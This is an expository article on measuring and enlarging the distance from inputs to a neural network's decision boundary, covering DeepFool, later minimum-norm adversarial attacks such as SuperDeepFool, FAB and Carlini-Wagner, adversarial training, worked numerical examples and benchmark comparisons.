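# The distance to the decision boundary in neural networks: how it is measured and enlarged, from DeepFool to margin training

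## What is a network's distance to the decision boundary, and why must it be estimated?

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "whale" or "turtle". These labels divide the space of possible images into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface between regions with different labels. An image far from this surface keeps its label under every small change to its pixels, but an image close to it can lose its label through a change too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

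Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined that term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and were the first to try to measure the distance. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The search found wrong labels at tiny distances, but it was slow and could not guarantee that no smaller change existed. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a much faster method that uses repeated linear approximation.

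The obvious reason to want the distance is resistance to tampering, and an older reason is performance on new data. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) surveys theoretical results in which a wide gap between the boundary and the training data limits how much worse a classifier does on new data than on the training data.

### Scores, margins and norms

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal.

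The word "margin" has two meanings that are often confused. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. If the scores are 12, 7 and 1 and the first class is correct, the logit margin is 5. The input margin is the distance from the input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and only this margin measures how large a change the classifier can withstand. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that we can compute the logit margin exactly, even for a deep network, but that computing the input margin is intractable.

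Multiplying every score by ten changes the logit margin but not the input margin. The scores become 120, 70 and 10, and the logit margin grows from 5 to 50. Every input keeps its label, so the boundary does not move. A large logit margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness.

A distance also needs a norm, a rule for turning a list of pixel changes into a single size. Three are in common use:

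- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate.

The vector (3, 4) has l1 norm 7, l2 norm 5 and l-infinity norm 4. For an 8-bit image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity limit of 1/255 lets every pixel change by one brightness level at once, while an l1 limit of 1/255 allows only one level of change in total across the image.

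### The one case with a formula

For a linear classifier with two classes the distance has an exact expression. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and let the sign of f decide the label. Here f is the difference between the two class scores, so for a correctly classified input |f(x)| is the logit margin. A change δ carries x to the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve: |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖ times ‖w‖∗, where the star marks the dual norm, the norm that measures gradients when distances use the norm in question. So δ must have size at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗, and some δ always attains that value. Hence

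distance from x to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗

The dual of l2 is l2 itself, while l1 and l-infinity are each other's duals. They swap because an l-infinity limit lets all coordinates move at once, so every weight contributes and their absolute values add up. Under an l1 limit, it is best to put the whole allowance on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so only that weight counts.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 4), then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. In l2 the distance is 20/5 = 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). In l-infinity the distance is 20/7, about 2.86, and we reach the boundary by lowering both coordinates by that amount. In l1 it is 20/4 = 5, and we reach the boundary by lowering only the second coordinate, from 4 to −1. If we multiply w and b by ten, f(x) becomes 200 and the l2 norm of w becomes 50, but the l2 distance is still 4 because dividing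 by the norm removes the arbitrary scale of the scores.

The support vector machine, the standard large-margin classifier of the 1990s, directly enlarges this ratio. Guo and Zhang describe the linear version, in which training makes ‖w‖ as small as possible while requiring the true class's score to lead by at least 1 on every example. Because the lead, which is the numerator, cannot fall below 1, shrinking the denominator ‖w‖ moves the boundary away from the data.

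The formula also shows why distances can be so small for images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that changing every coordinate of an input by ε can shift the score by εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The l-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the score grows with n, so imperceptible changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large shift. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, contrary to the earlier guess that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

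With more than two classes, there is one such ratio for each rival class, and the distance is the smallest of them. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, if one class trails by 2 points and the gap closes at 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is 2 units away. If another class trails by 3 points but the gap closes at 3 points per unit, its boundary is only 1 unit away.

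### What goes wrong in a deep network

For a deep network the question itself barely changes. Given an input x, find the smallest δ, in the chosen norm, for which the network assigns x + δ a different label from x. This δ is the minimal perturbation, and for a correctly classified input its size is the input margin. (For images one usually adds the condition that x + δ is still a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.)

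What is missing is a single w. The rate at which the scores change varies from place to place. One can take the gradient of the logit margin at x, the list of its rates of change with respect to each pixel, and use it where the formula had w:

linearised distance = logit margin / dual norm of its input gradient

Elsayed and colleagues derive this estimate by replacing each score with its linear approximation at x. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for any other.

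Solving the original problem exactly is hard. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Approximating the distance is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true l1 distance for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Certifying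 Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the most damaging change up to a fixed size is NP-hard too.

These theorems cover the worst case, and the distance may be easier to compute for a particular trained network. Some exact solvers have handled surprisingly large networks. But Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex could take a few hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. A study of robustness needs the distance for thousands of inputs, or repeatedly for every training example, so in practice people estimate it.

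### Upper limits, lower limits and estimates

An attack is an algorithm that looks for a misclassified point near x. The distance from x to any such point is an upper bound on the input margin, because the boundary is at least that close. A better attack can lower this bound by finding a closer misclassified point.

A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than some radius alters the label, so that radius is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. One common method uses the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a differentiable function of the kind considered here, this constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the function's domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Dividing the logit margin by its Lipschitz constant gives a value that never exceeds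 the true distance.

The linearised distance has the same numerator but uses only the gradient at x, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Two toy classifiers show how it can be too large or too small. Each takes a single number between 0.25 and 5 as input. Their logit margins are x² − 1 and √x − 1, so both have their boundary at x = 1.

| Logit margin | Input | True distance | Linearised distance | Attack that stops at x = 0.5 | Lower bound from the steepest slope |
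|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 1 | 3 | 2 | 8/6 ≈ 1.33 | 2.5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| √x − 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 3.5 | 1/1 = 1 |

The slope of x² − 1 flattens on the way to the boundary, so the tangent line reaches zero too soon and the estimate is too small. For √x − 1, the slope steepens and the estimate is larger than even the distance the attack finds. The score and gradient at x are not enough to tell which error will occur.

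### From distances to robust accuracy

Researchers usually summarise a network's robustness over a test set by the mean distance from inputs to the decision boundary or by robust accuracy. To compute the mean distance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each image's distance by the image's norm before averaging, so that bright and dark images count alike. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount ε.

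The distances determine the true robust accuracy at any budget ε, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose input margin is larger than ε. Plotted against ε, this share starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls, and the area under the curve is the mean distance if misclassified inputs count as distance zero. Distances can also be found from robustness checks at fixed budgets, though this takes more work. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a solver able to determine whether an input is robust at any fixed budget can find its distance by binary search.

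Tjeng and colleagues reasonably treat a rise in either number as an improvement in robustness, but the two can disagree. Suppose every test input is at distance 4 in network A, while in network B half are at distance 1 and half at distance 7, so both networks have a mean of 4. At a budget of 3, A's accuracy is 100% and B's is 50%. At a budget of 5, A's falls to 0% and B's is still 50%. Which network looks more robust therefore depends on the budget, and this is not visible from the mean or from accuracy at a single budget.

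Robust accuracy is rarely computed exactly. Tjeng and colleagues did so for a classifier of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Nearly all other published figures come from fixed-budget attacks, which can miss adversarial examples and therefore give only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

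The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear classifier this lowers the logit margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the attack succeeds exactly when ε exceeds the l-infinity distance. In the example above, that distance is 20/7, so an ε of 3 flips the label but an ε of 2 does not.

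On a deep network, one step often misses because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the permitted region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

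Adversarial training perturbs each training input to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD instead and reported robust accuracy above 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

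PGD can fail badly, and one cause is the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the input margin, but it can make the usual loss so flat that its computed gradient is zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack even though misclassified points lie nearby. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

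Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of them with a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by over ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test for new defences, but it has since become the common way to evaluate them. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

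## How does DeepFool estimate the distance?

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests one distance at a time. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which means it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The size of the perturbation it finds is the estimate of the input margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based the algorithm almost entirely on the formula for linear classifiers. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that linear model, and repeats both steps from the new point until the label changes.

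### The update for two classes

Let the sign of f decide the label, as before, but let f now be any differentiable function. Near a point xᵢ, the value f(xᵢ + r) is roughly f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r, where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient at xᵢ. The shortest r, in l2, that makes this expression zero is

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

Each step runs along the gradient and has length |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖, the linearised distance from xᵢ to the boundary. DeepFool adds the step to xᵢ and checks the sign of f. If the sign is still the same as at the original input x₀, it computes the gradient at the new point and steps again. It returns the sum of all the steps as the perturbation.

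The first step starts at x₀, so its length equals the linearised distance of the input. The later steps correct this estimate.

An ellipse is a convenient test case because we can compute the true distance. Let f(x, y) = x²/4 + y² − 1, which is negative inside the ellipse and positive outside, and start from (1, 0.5). There f = −0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 1), with squared length 1.25. The step is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 times the gradient, or (0.2, 0.4), which leads to (1.2, 0.9). There f = 0.17, so the sign has changed and the algorithm stops after one step. The perturbation has length 0.447. The nearest point on the ellipse is about (1.11, 0.83), at a distance of 0.350, so the estimate is 28% too large.

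Nearly all of this error is overshoot. The line from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9) crosses the ellipse after a distance of 0.353, but DeepFool does not search back along the line for the crossing.

Starting outside the ellipse, at (2, 2), we get a longer run. The true distance from there is 1.419.

| Steps taken | Point reached | f at that point | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
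| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 0.900 | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.137 | 1.359 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.006 | 1.442 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00001 | 1.446 |

This time the first step falls well short of the boundary, and the linearised distance of 0.970 is about a third too small. Later steps get closer and closer to the boundary but never cross it. The function f curves upward, so its tangent plane lies below it and every step lands outside the ellipse, where f is still positive.

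Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the same thing often happens in practice, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the point over the boundary. In this example, that raises the distance from 1.446 to 1.475 and leaves the point just inside the ellipse.

### Several classes and other norms

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary at every step. For each rival, it computes the gap between that class's score and the original class's score, along with the gradient of the gap. The size of the gap divided by the norm of its gradient is the linearised distance to that rival's boundary. DeepFool then moves the input to the nearest of these linearised boundaries.

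DeepFool treats the region with the original label as a polyhedron with one flat face per rival class, and steps to the nearest face. For a linear classifier the polyhedron is exact, so one step reaches the nearest boundary point. For a network it is only an approximation, and DeepFool computes a new one at every point it reaches, so it may move toward a different class from one step to the next. It stops as soon as the label differs from the original, whatever the new class is. Choosing the nearest face requires a gradient for every class at every step, whereas FGSM computes a single gradient in total.

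Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give versions of DeepFool for other norms, which divide the gap by the dual norm of its gradient and change the direction of the step to match. In l-infinity, every pixel moves by the same amount, the gap divided by the l1 norm of its gradient, up or down depending on the gradient's sign there. This resembles an FGSM step, except that the formula sets the step size for each image. In l1, only the coordinate with the largest gradient changes, as in the linear case. From (1, 0.5) in the ellipse example, the l-infinity step raises both coordinates by 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.333, and the l1 step raises only y, by 0.5.

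### DeepFool as a form of Newton's method

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable by following the tangent line to zero and repeating from there. An image classifier has thousands of variables but only one equation to satisfy, f(x) = 0, so the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions. DeepFool chooses the one closest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this makes their two-class algorithm an instance of the normal flow method, a known technique for underdetermined equations, which have more unknowns than conditions.

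Polyak and Tremba (2017) derive the same l1, l2 and l-infinity steps for a single equation in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, which does not mention classifiers. Each step has length |f| divided by the dual norm of the gradient.

They also prove that full Newton steps converge quadratically if the gradient changes at a limited rate and never becomes too small, and if the starting value of f is small enough. Quadratic convergence means that each step roughly squares the remaining error. In the last rows of the table, f falls from 0.137 to 0.006 and then to 0.00001. Such fast convergence would fit what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw on real networks, where DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

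The guarantee has limits. Polyak and Tremba shorten the step when the gradient is small compared with f, because a full step can then be very large, but DeepFool always takes the full step. Their theorem also assumes a smooth function, while a ReLU network has kinks where its gradient jumps. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (Pinta, 2025) extends the analysis to functions with kinks. If the method starts near the set of solutions, and the derivatives and the shape of that set meet further conditions, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the set by a factor that tends to zero as the steps continue.

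### Why the steps can miss the nearest point

These theorems don't establish which solution the steps will reach. Polyak and Tremba state that they cannot guarantee reaching the solution closest to the starting point, and they list an algorithm for finding it as a topic for future work. This is the difficulty for DeepFool, because the closest solution defines the input margin.

If the boundary is smooth at the point nearest the input, the straight line from the input to that point meets the boundary at a right angle. Otherwise, we could move along the boundary and get closer to the input. DeepFool doesn't enforce this condition, because each step takes the shortest path to the linearised boundary from the current point, which is no longer the input after the first step.

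In the run from (2, 2), the gradient at the start is (1, 4), so the first step goes mostly downward. Later gradients point more to the side and the path bends, but most of the movement has already happened by then. The path ends near (1.57, 0.62), while the nearest point of the ellipse is near (1.39, 0.72). DeepFool overestimates the distance by only 2% here, and overshoot doesn't cause the error, because the path never crosses the boundary. With many classes, the estimate can also be wrong because the class whose boundary looks nearest from the input may not be the one whose boundary is nearest.

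Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called DeepFool greedy and wrote that it need not find the minimal perturbation, though they believed the small perturbations it found in practice were good approximations. As with any attack, the size of a perturbation that changes the label is still an upper bound on the input margin. Later attacks, such as FAB and the one proposed in *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), add steps that take account of the original input.

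### The measurements of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks: two for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with FGSM and with the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. The table gives the average l2 size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm, with the time for one image in brackets. They measured the ImageNet times on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

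| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not reported |
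| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not reported |

The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative, because both methods search for a minimal perturbation. DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller, and it was more than thirty times faster on all four networks where both were run. That speed made measurements on ImageNet practical. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation with about 1/500 of the image's norm was enough on average to change the label.

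The gap to FGSM looks far larger, a factor of 25 for GoogLeNet, but part of it comes from how the comparison was set up. FGSM needs a preset step size ε. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them. Many images would have changed label at a smaller ε, so the FGSM column does not give the smallest successful step for each image. FGSM also changes all pixels by the same amount, which is efficient in l-infinity but wasteful in l2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in l-infinity on the four smaller networks, the ratio fell to between about 1.9 and 3. For LeNet, for example, the values for DeepFool and FGSM were 0.10 and 0.26 on MNIST, and 0.015 and 0.028 on CIFAR-10.

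The table shows that DeepFool came closer to the boundary than the two methods then in common use, the only ones it was compared with. The networks were ordinary ones with no defence against attack. The true distances for these networks were unknown, so nobody could tell how much closer a method could get.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's examples

In the same paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made an early attempt to enlarge the distance. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the previous learning rate, using only perturbed images. For each network, they used DeepFool to perturb the images for one version and FGSM for another. They then measured the average distance again with DeepFool.

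Training on DeepFool's examples raised the measured distance by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for Network in Network. It also slightly lowered the error on clean test images, from 22.6% to 20.0% for LeNet on CIFAR-10. Training on FGSM's examples raised the test error of Network in Network from 11.5% to 21.2% and that of LeNet on MNIST from 1% to 4.4%, and in some cases it reduced the measured distance.

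Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large, and tested this by fine-tuning a network on DeepFool's perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 and 3. The network became less robust as the factor increased. They reasoned that an oversized perturbation can change what the image shows. In their illustration, a handwritten 1 pushed far enough towards 7 begins to look like a 7, so training the network to keep calling it a 1 teaches it the wrong label.

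This is good evidence about their own procedure, but it does not show that training perturbations must always be minimal. They trained only on perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had changed the training loss and reported that using FGSM this way lowered the test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Two years later, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training with the same limit on perturbation size for every image, however close its boundary was, and the resulting networks still withstood PGD on many images.

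The size of the gain is also uncertain, because DeepFool both supplied the training examples and measured the result. A network can become harder for one attack to fool without its boundary moving away by the same amount. In another experiment in the paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned Network in Network on FGSM's examples at a tenth of the usual learning rate and tracked the distance with both attacks. FGSM showed a much larger improvement than DeepFool did, and it did not detect a loss of robustness in the first extra epoch. They concluded that weak attacks give wrong conclusions about robustness, which also applies to DeepFool wherever a better attack exists.

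### Tools built on the algorithm

Because DeepFool was fast and returned a direction as well as a distance, it soon became a component of other methods. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used it to build a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever an image plus v still has its original label, DeepFool finds a small extra change that takes the perturbed image to the boundary, and the algorithm adds this change to v. If v exceeds a chosen size, the algorithm shrinks it to that size. It makes several passes through the set until v changes the labels of enough images.

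The resulting v was computed from 10,000 training images with an l-infinity limit of 10, compared with about 250 for the brightest pixel of an average image. It changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of unseen images on six ImageNet networks. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. Fine-tuning the VGG-F network on such perturbations helped only a little, since a newly computed v still changed the labels of 76% of images, down from 94%.

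A universal perturbation is not minimal for any one image. In the l2 version, its size was about 4% of the average image norm, roughly 15 to 20 times the average that DeepFool had measured for individual images on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. If the shortest paths to the boundary pointed in unrelated directions for different images, adding them up should not produce a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues concluded from its existence that the parts of the boundary near different images are geometrically correlated.

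The l1 version of DeepFool changes very few pixels, but by so much that their values leave the permitted range. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) ran it on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, and found that it changed almost every label by altering about one pixel in 2,700. When they clipped the altered pixels to the permitted range, the success rate fell to 13%. The l2 and l-infinity versions spread the change over almost all pixels, so clipping makes little difference.

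SparseFool first runs the l2 version of DeepFool to find a boundary point and computes the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. It then treats the boundary as a flat plane through that point and moves the image towards that plane one coordinate at a time, starting with the coordinate that helps most and moving to the next when a pixel reaches its limit. If the label hasn't changed by the time the image reaches the plane, the procedure starts again from the new image. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool needed to change 2.4 times fewer pixels than JSMA, an older attack that ranks pixels by their influence on the scores, and ran 15.5 times faster.

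SparseFool relies on the decision boundary having low mean curvature near the data. Modas and colleagues cite several studies that found this in leading networks. Mean curvature is an average over directions, so a boundary with a low value can still bend sharply in a few of them. The boundary is also flat only locally. Modas and colleagues had expected one pass of SparseFool to be enough, but a large change to a few pixels often moved the image beyond the flat region, where the plane no longer approximated the boundary well.

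A flat boundary helps DeepFool find the right direction, but it does not make the linearised distance accurate. Suppose f is an increasing but curved function of a single weighted sum of the image's pixels, w·x. The boundary is then a plane, and every gradient is parallel to w. If DeepFool's steps converge, they lead straight to the nearest boundary point, but the first step can be too short or too long, as in the examples x² − 1 and √x − 1.

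## How close do DeepFool and later attacks come to the true distance?

The 2015 measurements did not establish how close DeepFool's perturbations come to the minimum size. Later researchers checked whether these perturbations meet the conditions that a minimal perturbation must satisfy, built attacks that find smaller perturbations, and computed the exact distance for networks small enough to allow it.

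### Two conditions for a minimal perturbation

A minimal l2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary, because we could shorten one that went past it. Where the boundary is smooth, the perturbation is also perpendicular to it, and so parallel to the gradient of f at the perturbation's endpoint. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether DeepFool's perturbations meet both conditions on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

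To test the first condition, they computed DeepFool perturbations for 1,000 images on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of moderate size. They multiplied each perturbation by factors between 0.2 and 1 and counted how many still changed the label. If the perturbations were minimal, the count would fall sharply as soon as the factor dropped below 1. It fell sharply only near 0.9, so a typical DeepFool perturbation was about a tenth too long even in its own direction. The likely reason is overshoot, as in the ellipse example.

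They tested the second condition by computing the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, which is 1 when the two are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a much larger network with about 36 million weights. A cosine of 0.21 means an angle of 78 degrees. If the boundary were flat, a path at that angle would be almost five times as long as the shortest one. These cosines are a rough guide, because they use the gradient at the end of the perturbation rather than at the point where the perturbation crosses the boundary, and the gradient can change direction between the two points.

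A perturbation can satisfy both conditions, ending on the boundary and meeting it at a right angle, and still be far too long. If the boundary is an ellipse, for example, the perturbation to the point farthest from the input satisfies both. The right-angle condition also need not hold for the shortest perturbation, because the boundary of a ReLU network has corners and the nearest boundary point may be one of them.

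### Correcting the direction

In the ellipse example, searching back along DeepFool's line from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9) cuts the estimate from 0.447 to 0.353. The true distance is 0.350. The remaining error arises because the line crosses the boundary 7 degrees away from perpendicular.

SuperDeepFool, the attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proposed, corrects the direction with a projection. It takes the total displacement from the original input x₀ to the current point x and keeps only the part that lies along the gradient at x:

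new x = x₀ + [(x − x₀)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²] ∇f(x)

In the example, the displacement is (0.2, 0.4) and the gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is (0.6, 1.8). Their dot product is 0.84 and the squared length of the gradient is 3.6, so the new displacement is 0.84/3.6 times the gradient, or (0.14, 0.42). Searching back along this line gives a distance of 0.350, which matches the true value to three decimals.

Most of the improvement here still comes from the search back. The projected point (1.14, 0.92) is itself 0.443 from the input, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' loop, as written, would stop there because the label has already changed. The projection helps more in the run from (2, 2), where DeepFool approached the ellipse from outside and reached a distance of 1.446. The projected point is still outside the ellipse, so the loop runs DeepFool again from there and projects again. The distance falls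 to 1.433 after one such round and 1.425 after two, against a true value of 1.419.

The projection is closely related to the linearised distance. If x lies on the boundary, the length of the projected displacement is the distance from x₀ to the plane tangent to the boundary at x. DeepFool's first step also measures the distance to a plane, but it computes that plane from the gradient at the input, which may be a poor guide to the boundary.

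Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of combining DeepFool steps with projections on CIFAR-10. DeepFool alone gave a median l2 distance of 0.15 and used 14 gradients per image. Alternating single DeepFool steps with single projections gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, and following each DeepFool step with three projections gave 0.14 with 26. The best version ran DeepFool until the label changed and then projected once, repeating both as needed. It gave 0.10 with 32 gradients. They speculate that repeated projections undo progress towards the boundary.

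On WRN-28-10, this version raised the average cosine from 0.21 to 0.80. A cosine of 0.80 still corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so even SuperDeepFool often fails to meet the second condition, at least by the paper's measure.

### Other ways to search for the nearest point

The best-known successor to DeepFool is Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017. Like the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, it replaces the requirement of a wrong label with a penalty. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, gives its objective as

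size of the change + c · z(changed input)

where z falls as the input gets closer to misclassification and c sets the balance between the two terms. In the basic version without a chosen target class, z is the logit margin, cut off at zero once the label has changed.

The difficulty is choosing c. Take the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and an input whose logit margin is 20, so that the true l2 distance is 4. Each unit of movement along the shortest path lowers the logit margin by 5. Before it reaches the boundary, the l2 attack minimises t² + c(20 − 5t), where t is the distance moved. With c = 1 the minimum is at t = 2.5, and the label never changes. With any c of at least 1.6, the attack travels the full distance and stops at the boundary. For a deep network the right c is unknown and differs from image to image, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation with different values. In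 the experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, it computed up to 90,000 gradients per image.

ALMA (2021) instead adjusts the weight on misclassification during a single run. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, to raise the weight while the predicted label is still correct and lower it once the label is wrong.

DDN (2019), short for "decoupled direction and norm", needs no weight. It maintains a radius around the original input, and at each iteration it takes a gradient step towards misclassification and then rescales the displacement from the input to that radius. DDN shrinks the radius by a small percentage if the resulting point is misclassified and enlarges it otherwise. The point therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while the gradient steps turn the displacement towards a direction in which the boundary is closer.

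FMN (2021) extends this idea from l2 to other norms. Until it finds a misclassified point, it sets the radius to the size of the current displacement plus the remaining linearised distance to the boundary. After that, it changes the radius by a percentage that shrinks towards zero, so the radius settles.

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, is the closest to DeepFool in method. Like DeepFool, it linearises the network at the current point, but it computes two projections onto the resulting flat boundary, one from the current point and one from the original input, both within the permitted pixel range. It then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB moves it part of the way back towards the original input. In the ellipse example, linearising at (1.2, 0.9) and projecting the original input gives (1.112, 0.835), which is just across the boundary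 and 0.353 from the original input. Unlike SuperDeepFool's projection, this one uses the value of f at the current point as well as the gradient, so it corrects for the overshoot.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all of these attacks. The table gives the median l2 distance each attack found, for pixel values between 0 and 1, with the number of gradients per image in brackets. ResNet-50 is a common ImageNet network.

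| Attack | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
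| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

DeepFool's medians are about 2.9, 3.4 and 1.7 times the smallest ones in the table. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance, so DeepFool overestimated the medians by at least these factors, far more than the 2015 comparison suggested. DeepFool can also be badly wrong about the relative robustness of two networks, because its error can differ between them. Adversarial training increased ResNet-50's median distance by a factor of 4.4 when measured with DeepFool, but by a factor of 8.9 when measured with SuperDeepFool.

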